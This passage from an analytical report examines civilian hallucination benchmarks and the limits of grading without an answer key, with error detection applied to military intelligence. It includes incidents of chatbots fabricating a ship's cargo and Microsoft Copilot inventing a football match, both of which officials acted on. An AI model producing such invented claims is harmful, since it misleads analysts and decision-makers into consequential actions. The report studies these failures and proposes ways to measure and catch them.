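All the rates are below 10%, but the samples are too small to show whether a model's true rate differs between fields. Each model has an average of about 62 findings per field. GPT-5.2's rate of 2.86% would result from one hallucinated finding in 35. A model with no hallucinated findings in 62 could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 5%.

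The definition also matters, because DDR-Bench's rate does not include false statements. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models were repeating facts memorised in training. In the hospital records, for example, a query sometimes returned an incomplete list of a patient's drugs, and the model added others that doctors often prescribe for the same condition. A model listing an air-defence battery's equipment could likewise add the radar that such batteries usually have. If this battery had no radar, the statement would be false and the rate would not include it.

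GPT-5.2's rates of 0%, 0% and 2.86% do not measure how often its analysis is wrong, because other failures were common. Its findings supported only about 37% of the facts on the researchers' checklists. The researchers examined 206 failures by all the models and attributed 58% to not exploring the database fully. In other cases a model misread the data, for instance by mistaking a downward trend for an upward one.

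Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, looked at ordinary use instead. Their benchmark, AuthenHallu, consists of 400 real conversations from April to August 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the 800 answers. The rate varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
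| Mathematics and numbers | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendars | 60% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

The 0% in the last row is far below the 58% that Dahl and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although GPT-4 is a much stronger model than most of those in AuthenHallu. Explaining a legal concept is a different task from naming the author of an obscure opinion. A planner who borrowed "the rate for law" could therefore choose either figure.

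These topic rates are rough, and they describe old models. The 24 topics averaged only about 17 conversations each. One small model, Vicuna-13B, produced almost half of the conversations. The annotators, who had studied computing, agreed only moderately with one another, and a single annotator labelled half of the data. About a third of the hallucinations were answers that conflicted with the user's request but could still be entirely true, such as a description of amphetamines when the user had asked how to make them.

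Models may rank similarly in two fields even if their hallucination rates differ. For the 15 model configurations without web search in *HalluHard*, the rank correlation between rates in law and on medical guidelines, calculated from the published results, is about 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). But their average rate was 55% in law and 88% on medical guidelines.

That correlation is partly due to some very small models, which did badly in both fields. The ranking of closely matched models was less consistent between fields. Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower rate than the non-reasoning version of GPT-5.2 in law (44.8% against 46.4%), but a much higher one on medical guidelines (85.6% against 72.7%).

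Other studies found less agreement between fields. Ravichander and colleagues report that models that did well at summarising also tended to do well at simplifying texts, but that results in no single field strongly predicted results in the others. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model on law, GPT-5.1 on business and Grok 4 on health. Choosing test questions on the right topic does not guarantee the right ranking either. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that different sets of questions relevant to the same use sometimes reversed the order of the models.

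When rankings do agree, it may be because the tests have similar designs. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with a similar design, such as the same score format, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same quality. The legal and medical parts of *HalluHard* share a format and a judge, which may have raised the correlation between them.

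*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) also looks for a common cause inside the models. The researchers trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from the activity of individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a model. They tested five small models in six fields, including law and finance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in other fields. The researchers conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields. But the task format changed too. The legal task was to identify a case's holding, and the financial one was to judge whether a phrase was positive or negative, so the classifiers may have failed because of the new format rather than the new field.

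Some evidence suggests that a general ability does carry over. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a correlation of 0.832 between how accurately 14 models described people and things in Chinese and how well they detected hallucinations in text. The paper suggests that both tasks depend mainly on the facts a model remembers. If so, a good score would be a weaker guide to performance on classified subjects.

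### Floor, overestimate or ranking

The most pessimistic of three positions on the civilian rates is that military error rates will be at least as high. Military questions often concern rare facts and have not appeared in any published test, and an enemy may plant false reports. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that larger models did better on benchmark tasks but hallucinated more on other tasks.

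Models can also fail in military use in ways that a hallucination rate does not measure. *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy* (Hou and Lax, 2026) reviews research in which models sometimes defaulted to aggressive or biased recommendations when a situation was ambiguous.

However, not every difference between civilian and military work makes hallucination more likely. Magesh et al. and Fan et al. chose hard questions, whereas much military staff work is routine. With the assumed rates above, an office that used the model for summaries 95% of the time and for retrieval questions 5% of the time would have an overall rate of 2.9%, far below the 17% for Lexis+ AI. Escalatory advice is a serious danger, but it is a separate failure and does not raise the hallucination rate. The civilian rates may well be a minimum for closed-book questions about obscure units, but not for military work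 in general.

The optimistic view is that civilian rates overstate military error, because armed forces can choose the documents their tools draw on, limit the tools to a few tasks and require them to abstain when the documents contain no answer. Web search greatly reduced Opus 4.5's hallucinations on medical guidelines, and large models have invented little when summarising records they were given.

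The main problem with this position is that legal research tools already search curated databases, and Westlaw's tool still hallucinated on 33% of the questions in Magesh and colleagues' test. Curated reports can also be out of date. DDR-Bench's low rates are weak support because they don't count false statements. The optimists are most likely to be right about summaries of a fixed set of documents, where the reader wants to know only what the documents contain.

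The most cautious position is that civilian hallucination rates show only which tasks are riskier. In both medical and general tests, models have usually hallucinated less when summarising a supplied text than when recalling obscure facts. The rates themselves vary too much with the system, the difficulty of the task and the scoring method to apply to military use.

One objection is that rankings can change too. Without web search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated about half as often in law as on medical guidelines, but with search it hallucinated slightly more often in law. This weakens rankings of fields more than rankings of tasks, because the order changed when the model gained access to documents, which is also what distinguishes summaries from closed-book questions.

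A more serious objection is that a ranking doesn't show whether even the safest task is safe enough. A commander may know that summaries are less risky than answers the model gives from memory, but not whether 1 summary in 100 is wrong or 1 in 5. The cautious position still fits the evidence best, and a ranking is enough to decide what to test first. A force that can test only one use before deployment should test answering from memory, unless it can simply forbid that use.

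## Measuring error when there is no answer key

When a military force uses its own questions to test a model, graders in practice check the answers against a reference standard, such as a database or an expert panel. This standard substitutes for the ground truth, meaning what is actually the case, and it can be wrong. Lawyers and doctors usually have a good reference standard, but intelligence analysts often have a poor one or none, so the measured hallucination rate for military use can be far off even if the test is otherwise well designed.

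### What graders compare answers with

| Reference standard | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case database | who wrote an opinion, how the court ruled | does not list what a case means |
| Patient record | whether a summary matches the record | the record may be wrong |
| Expert panel | questions with no written answer | experts disagree, or share a mistake |
| Later event | whether a forecast came true | comes late, and action may change the event |
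| Captured document | what an enemy planned or owned on a certain date | rare, and may be outdated or forged |
| None | nothing | common for questions about intentions |

A court database is close to ground truth because the court's decision is itself the fact being checked. A patient record is further from ground truth because it contains what somebody wrote about the patient, so graders can use it to check a summary but not a diagnosis.

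Expert graders agreed fairly well in Magesh and colleagues' legal study and in Seifi and Seyfi's check of medical references. Intelligence reports seem harder to grade. In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people scored the reasoning in 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria based on US analytic standards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single grader's score had a reliability of 0.37, which the researchers class as poor. Averaging three graders' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90.

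The graders were humanities postgraduates with two hours of training, so professionals might agree more often. But each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, and real problems don't, so agreement in practice might be lower. Agreement also doesn't make a panel right, since fifteen analysts who had all read the same false report could agree perfectly.

Graders may also read their own opinions into a report. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* re-examines a study in which people estimated the probabilities that intelligence reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their personal forecasts, which casts doubt on whether the estimates reflected the content of the reports.

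American intelligence agencies have mostly graded how analysts work. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that evaluation teams reviewed the methods behind reports, but no system tracked how often the estimates were right. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, calls for accurate judgments but notes that graders can assess accuracy only "when all necessary information is available". A language model that cites sources and explains uncertainty could therefore do well in a review of method even if it gave the wrong location for a missile site.

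### Answers that come late or never

Some intelligence questions never get an answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser's example is judgments about leaders' preferences and mindsets. Even questions about the past can stay open. In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, but they had too little information to prove it. A grader who marks a model's answer against that estimate measures whether the model agrees with the agencies, not whether it is correct.

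Vague wording can also make a statement impossible to score. If an analyst had written in 2014 that Bashar al-Assad would "likely be deposed from power soon", reasonable people could have disagreed about whether an exile two years later proved it right. Stating a deadline would have prevented that disagreement. If graders leave out statements they cannot check, a model that writes vaguely may appear more accurate than one that makes specific claims.

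Other questions can be answered only after somebody acts. If a target file places a commander in a certain building, the force may learn whether that was true only by raiding or striking it. The force then has outcomes only for the targets it chose, presumably those with the strongest evidence, so their error rate probably understates the rate in the remaining files.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. MITRE, an American research organisation, quotes analysts who object that when a forecast event does not happen, the forecast may have been right or wrong. For example, a warning of an attack might lead a garrison to reinforce its base, which might persuade the enemy to call off the attack. A grader who knew only that no attack came could not tell whether the warning had been accurate.

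An assessment made after a strike may rely on the same source used to choose the target. Suppose an informant reports that a house is a weapons store, and a language model copies the claim into a target file. After the strike, drone video shows that the house has collapsed, but not what it contained. The informant reports that weapons burned inside, but this only repeats the original claim. A search of the rubble would provide independent evidence, but the force may be unable to enter the area.

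### How a fallible grader distorts a rate

A grader can miss a hallucination or flag a sound output by mistake. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated outputs that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the grader passes. The share of outputs flagged, which is the observed hallucination rate, is then:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

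Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The paper counts correct answers instead of hallucinations, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

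Suppose the graders flag 10% of a model's outputs and their specificity is 0.98, so they wrongly flag 2% of sound outputs. The true rate depends heavily on their sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | True hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 29% |

In the last row, about 286 of every 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination. The graders catch 86 of them and wrongly flag 14 of the 714 sound outputs, for a total of 100 flags. Low sensitivity is a realistic concern in intelligence work because a grader who has only the agency's holdings can notice a claim that contradicts them, but not a false claim that also appears in them.

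Measuring graders' sensitivity requires a set of outputs already known to contain hallucinations, including the kinds that graders tend to miss. Legal researchers can build such a set by reading the opinions, but nobody can build one without ground truth, so the sensitivity has to be guessed. With a specificity of 0.98, an observed rate of 10% implies a true rate of about 8% if graders catch every hallucination, or 100% if they catch only one in ten.

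A small set of known hallucinations narrows the range but leaves it wide. If graders catch 12 of 20, their sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The true rate in the example would then be between about 11% and 22%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two numbers.

Mistaken flags matter most when a model rarely hallucinates, because the same graders would report a 2% hallucination rate for a model that never hallucinated. A force that needs to know whether a rate is below 1% must therefore have somebody recheck every flag.

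### How many clean trials show a low rate

Even with perfect graders, a short test without errors is weak evidence that a model rarely hallucinates. If a model's true hallucination rate is p, the chance that n independent trials contain no hallucination is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the true rate after an error-free test, a method called the rule of three.

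Thirty trials without a hallucination leave an upper limit of 10% on the hallucination rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and showing that it is below 0.1%, the figure Primer advertises, takes about 3,000. A single hallucination in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for drug trials in which no patient suffered a suspected side effect. It also advises researchers to consider how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. The same caution applies to hallucinations. If graders catch only 30% of them, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.3 × n), and a force would need about 1,000 trials with no detected hallucinations to show that the rate is below 1%.

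The trials must also be independent, so 300 claims taken from ten reports would not be enough. The limit applies only to the kind of work tested.

### Scoring analysts' forecasts

Researchers can sometimes score intelligence work against later events. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal versions of the reports gave numerical probabilities for many forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

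| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts scored | 1,514 |

The last step removed 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with incomplete data. Two outside experts determined the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

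The analysts did very well. In 94% of cases, they gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened, or 50% or less to one that did not. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The analysts scored 0.074, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always answers 50%.

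The forecasts were mainly underconfident. When the researchers made them more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Language models have tended to be overconfident, as Dahl and colleagues found on legal questions.

The 94% covers only the 39% of judgments that the researchers scored, so it does not mean that intelligence reports are wrong 6% of the time. The study did not score explanatory judgments, such as the probable cause of a past event, which made up a quarter of the total. Yet a model mostly writes statements about the past and present when it summarises reports or assembles a target file.

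Accuracy may also have been lower where outcomes were unclear. Mandel and Barnes tested this by coding unknown outcomes as 0.5 and partial ones as 0.25 or 0.75, and the Brier score rose only to 0.090. But this test could not have revealed many serious errors, because a fully confident forecast adds only 0.25 to the total when the outcome is coded as 0.5, whereas one that proves wrong can add 1.

A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored after the researchers translated words such as "likely" into numbers. The scored forecasts were also accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this Canadian work and reports that most intelligence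 organisations still do not track their accuracy. An agency that did could score a model and its analysts on the same questions.

### Substitutes for an answer key

An agency can test a model on historical cases whose answers are now known, but the model may have learned those answers in training. Suppose the agency gives it the reports that US agencies had in 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes. Its training text almost certainly mentions that inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, so a correct answer would not show that it had analysed the reports well.

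*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even partial knowledge of an outcome greatly inflates measured forecasting accuracy. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the true outcome, the error halves, and the Brier score, which squares the error, falls by 75%. In the paper's analysis, the inflation is greatest for outcomes that surprised forecasters and that the training text covered well. Both conditions apply to the Iraqi case.

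Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models failed such a check even though every event had occurred after their training data ended. The models did better on the earlier events, probably because their knowledge was less out of date for those. A sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model whose training ended earlier.

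Classified cases that never became public largely avoid leakage, but hindsight can still affect which ones the testers choose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that questions based on news reports favour events that happened, because journalists seldom report that nothing occurred. A set of famous intelligence cases might likewise contain many real attacks and few false alarms, so a model that always predicted an attack would do well on it.

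Planted questions avoid both problems if the force writes them about things it already knows. For example, testers could disguise reports about their own frigates as reports on a foreign navy, and mix questions about them into the model's ordinary workload. The force knows where its frigates were, so it can check whether an answer is true, not just whether it matches a document. But its own crews were not trying to deceive anyone, and the testers may write clearer reports than a real source would. The measured error rate is therefore likely to be lower than the rate for questions about an enemy.

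Testers can also plant false statements in a model's outputs to measure the graders' sensitivity. The correction formula can then use this measurement instead of a guess, though it will be too high if planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own.

A more common substitute is to score groundedness alone. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool from the defence contractor ASRC Federal that splits an answer into claims and searches a set of documents for support for each one. In a trial on US Army manuals, the tool verified 18 of the 22 claims in one answer, giving a "confidence score" of 81.8%. It also detected that a model had expanded PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement" instead of the manual's "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

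Groundedness works well for manuals because the current manual defines Army doctrine. But a source can be wrong, as Adams and Banerjee acknowledge, and an answer could score 100% even if every claim came from a report planted by an enemy. Graders can reduce this weakness by also checking whether the model passed on warnings about its sources. ODNI lists possible deception and the age of the information among the factors that analysts should describe. This check would catch a summary that dropped a warning, but not a deception that nobody had suspected.

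The cheapest substitute for an answer key is a second language model that judges the first one's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well such judges did on questions with known answers. It scored them by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. This score is also the denominator of the formula that corrects for a judge's errors. When Google's Gemma 4 31B judged answers by the older Gemma 3, it scored 0.64 in mathematics but only 0.18 in biology. It scored 0.53 on biology answers by Qwen 2.5.

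A planner therefore can't measure a judge's sensitivity on legal answers and assume it will be the same for intelligence. A weak judge also makes the correction unstable. Dividing by 0.18 turns an error of one percentage point in the observed rate into one of more than five points in the corrected rate. In the biology test, applying one model's correction to both models made the less accurate model appear, with confidence, to be the better one.

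A judge may also share the first model's mistakes. If both models learned from the same inaccurate web page about a regiment's commander, the judge would probably accept the wrong name. Comparing the judge with human graders would reveal the error only where the humans knew the right name.

Comparing two error rates can be easier than measuring either one. CSIS recommends "uplift studies", in which staff do the same task with and without AI. If graders catch half of the errors in both sets of work and never flag a sound statement, both measured error rates will be half the true rates, but their ratio will be correct. The ratio will be wrong if graders catch a smaller share of the errors in the AI-assisted work, which could happen if its smoother writing makes mistakes harder to notice.

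## How errors are caught before anyone acts on them

A hallucination does most of its harm when somebody acts on it, and other people usually read the model's output first. The number of errors they miss depends as much on their checking as on the model.

### What is left after checking

The detection rate is the share of hallucinations that checkers catch before anyone acts on them. The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong afterwards:

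residual error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a law firm uses a research tool that hallucinates on 17% of its answers, as Lexis+ AI did in 2024, and the firm's lawyers catch 95% of those hallucinations. Suppose also that an intelligence unit uses a model that hallucinates on 3% of its answers, but its analysts catch 20% of those hallucinations. All of these numbers except the 17% are assumptions.

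| User | Hallucination rate | Detection rate | Residual error rate | Wrong answers left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 17% | 95% | 0.85% | 8.5 |
| Intelligence unit | 3% | 20% | 2.4% | 24 |

The intelligence unit's model hallucinates far less often than the law firm's, but nearly three times as many of its errors go uncaught. The unit would have to catch about 72% of the hallucinations to do as well as the law firm.

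The formula assumes that checkers correct the errors they catch and add none of their own. If the law firm discarded the flawed answers it caught instead of correcting them, it would keep about 839 of every 1,000, and 1.0% of those would be wrong. The unit also matters because, if the rates are per answer, an answer with two hallucinations is still wrong when the checker finds only one.

An average detection rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose a model's output contains 100 hallucinations, of which 60 are invented documents and 40 are misreadings of real ones. Checkers who look up every document but rarely read it might catch 95% of the invented documents and 25% of the misreadings. They would catch 67 errors, and 30 of the 33 they missed would be misreadings.

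Detection also depends on how much time the checkers have. If a model drafts 100 reports a day and a proper check takes 30 minutes, checking them all takes 50 hours. A unit with ten hours available can check 20. If its checkers choose those 20 at random and catch 95% of the errors in them, the overall detection rate is 19%. If a faster model doubles the output to 200 reports, the detection rate halves. A unit can improve on this by first checking the reports that somebody is about to act on.

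Few studies measure how often errors are detected in realistic work. The second model that screened the OpenManus agent's fabrications detected 73% of them, but that gives little indication of how many a tired analyst would catch.

### Who checks, and with what

| Field | Who checks | What they can compare the output with | Usual time before someone acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | opposing lawyer, judge | public case databases | weeks or months | few people read every cited opinion in full |
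| Medicine | treating clinician, second clinician, sometimes the patient | chart, new examination or test | minutes to days | rereading the chart cancels the time saved |
| Intelligence | the analyst, a reviewer, readers with clearance | original reporting, if they have access to it | hours to weeks | few readers, and no opponent among them |
| Targeting | intelligence staff, legal adviser, commander | target database, imagery, damage estimates | minutes to months | reviewers may all rely on the same record |

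Law has the best conditions for catching an error. The opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find one, anyone can look up a case in a minute or two, and courts punish lawyers who file invented material. Even so, the judges in *Farris* found the invented quotations only after an odd file name made them suspicious.

In medicine, the patient is an extra source of evidence. A man whose summary lists a drug he has never taken can object, and a second clinician can examine him again instead of relying on the chart. The main problem is that a doctor who rereads the whole record to check the summary saves no time, so busy doctors will probably skim instead, and some errors will get through.

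American intelligence agencies have rules that should help catch errors. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments. A companion, Directive 206, requires them to cite the sources behind finished reports, so a reviewer can trace a claim about a ship's cargo to the intercept or document it came from.

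But the reviewer needs permission to open that source. Agencies keep some material in compartments open only to people approved for that subject. A reviewer outside the compartment can see that a claim has a citation but cannot tell whether the source supports it. Secrecy also keeps the report from the people best placed to correct it. A ship's crew knows what is on board but, unlike an opposing lawyer or a patient, never sees the claim.

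Targeting may involve several reviews, each with a different purpose. A legal adviser considers whether a strike on the target as described would be lawful. Other staff estimate how much harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians and buildings. Both reviews depend on the target file identifying the building correctly. If the file describes a school as a naval barracks, the lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve an unlawful strike.

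US doctrine has a separate step, called target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The step is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times.

The pace of a campaign can leave little time for these checks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 within a month. Checking each of the first 1,000 target files for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock for that day. Planners had probably prepared many of those files before the war, when they had more time. Targets that appear during the fighting, such as a moving missile launcher, may leave only minutes for a check.

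### Two readers of the same draft

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but an error in an AI draft that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, the two together will therefore miss more than the 9% expected if they missed errors independently.

Suppose 70% of the errors are easy to spot, such as an impossible date, and each reviewer catches 95% of those. The other 30% are hard, such as a plausible conclusion that the cited document doesn't support, and each reviewer catches 10% of those. Each reviewer then catches 69.5% of all errors. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss about 9%. In fact they miss about 24%, nearly all of them hard errors, even though neither reviewer influences the other:

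0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.9² ≈ 0.245

The reviewers may also influence each other. The second may read less carefully after seeing the first one's approval, and the first may do the same knowing that someone else will check later. Both see only the evidence that the model selected, so if the draft leaves out a report that contradicts its conclusion, neither reviewer will learn of it from the draft.

A second reviewer is more independent if she receives the question and the original documents without the draft, writes her own answer and then compares it with the draft. This takes about as long as doing the work without AI, so an agency would have time for it only on reports that might lead to serious action. It also doesn't catch errors in the original documents, because both answers rely on them.

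### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. It makes checkers miss more errors, even when they have the right documents and enough time.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in a security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with the most. Responses also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

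If soldiers respond the same way, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to accept a wrong answer. But the participants came from the general public, and their mistakes had no consequences. They also judged pictures of aircraft, which is a different task from checking a written report against its sources.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

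That difference is an average over all six cases. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Part of that gap is probably not automation bias but the benefit of the correct advice the first group received on the same cases. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that bad advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of training.

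A low hallucination rate may make checkers less effective. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a report is a different task, but an analyst who has found no errors in the last 50 reports may well read the next one less closely. If so, the two terms of the residual error formula are linked, and a better model reduces the residual error rate by less than its lower hallucination rate suggests.

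### The Chinese ship report

A false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme got past several people who could have stopped it. It circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September. CNN's account relies on four unnamed sources.

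An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Schuler relays that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and produced the false finding about the cargo. The chatbot therefore had documents to work from, but nobody has published whether it invented a detail, misread an intercept or drew a conclusion that its sources did not support.

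The analyst did not notice the mistake and used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The report's familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product. An officer who saw a chatbot's reply might have asked for the evidence, but the officers who received this report had no obvious sign that a chatbot had supplied its central claim.

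Commanders then prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military aircraft already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when they discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called the operation off, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

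Retellings differ on who caught the error. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations command analyst found that the report was AI-generated. But the passage of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credits officials and says the analyst put the report together. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also credits officials. The Jerusalem Post's version probably comes from a misreading of CNN's sentence, where "analyst" comes just before "and found". The difference matters because the analyst's own check failed and other people caught the error.

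The checks missed this error before the report circulated and before aircraft took off, but caught it before anyone boarded the ship. A detection rate therefore needs a stated deadline for catching an error. A force that counted only completed boardings as failures would record a success here, although it had sent up aircraft and risked a clash with China.

The Maritime Executive is fairly relaxed about the outcome, calling it a misuse of resources because officials caught the mistake in time. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the imminent boarding may have prompted the closer look. A false claim about a less alarming cargo might have stayed in the files, where another analyst's chatbot could later retrieve it as evidence.

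CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. An official familiar with the military's AI systems told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added. Without the model's name, outsiders cannot compare the error with that model's published hallucination rates.

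This single incident can't establish an error rate. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, but the published accounts give no count of them. To estimate how often errors get past the checks, inspectors would have to recheck a random sample of the AI-assisted reports that analysts had circulated, including those that nobody had doubted.

According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called on inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and find out whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed.

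The senators also want tradecraft standards to ensure that no circulated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No number of error-free reports could prove that a force had met that standard, because the rule of three always leaves an upper limit above zero on the error rate. The standard would still be useful as a reason to check more. According to Schuler, military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Analysts also face growing pressure to use AI to send out reports faster, TechSpot adds, which leaves less time for checking.

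### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 the British force West Midlands Police missed an error that an online search could have caught. The force was advising on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should be allowed to attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Its intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that had never taken place. The authorities barred the visiting supporters from the Villa game, which was played on 6 November.

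In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had previously told the committee that it came from a Google search. The police also relied on disputed claims about violence at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, so the decision to impose the ban might have been the same without the invented match.

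The invented football match was easy to detect, because fixtures are public and checking one takes a minute. But a good reference standard raises the detection rate only if somebody consults it before the decision, and apparently nobody did. The error was discovered only after the decision it had supported. The Chinese ship report would have been much harder to check, because the evidence included classified intercepts, yet officials caught that error before anyone boarded the ship.

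### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. Reported tolls vary and include an estimated 120 children killed, according to The Decoder, and 168 dead, most of them children, according to TechSpot. According to published accounts, the central error was in the military's own records, before any language model was involved, though senators and journalists often mention the strike together with the Chinese ship report as an AI failure.

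American intelligence had classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic problem as a military record that was not updated after the site changed. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays American press reports.

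In 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged the changes in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times after that without updating the database. The imagery they used was seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

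Further reviews of the same material added little because each reviewer who relied on the database would find the same outdated entry. An independent source could have exposed the mistake. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target records with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This check would not need to be very accurate to be useful, provided that staff had time to examine what it flagged.

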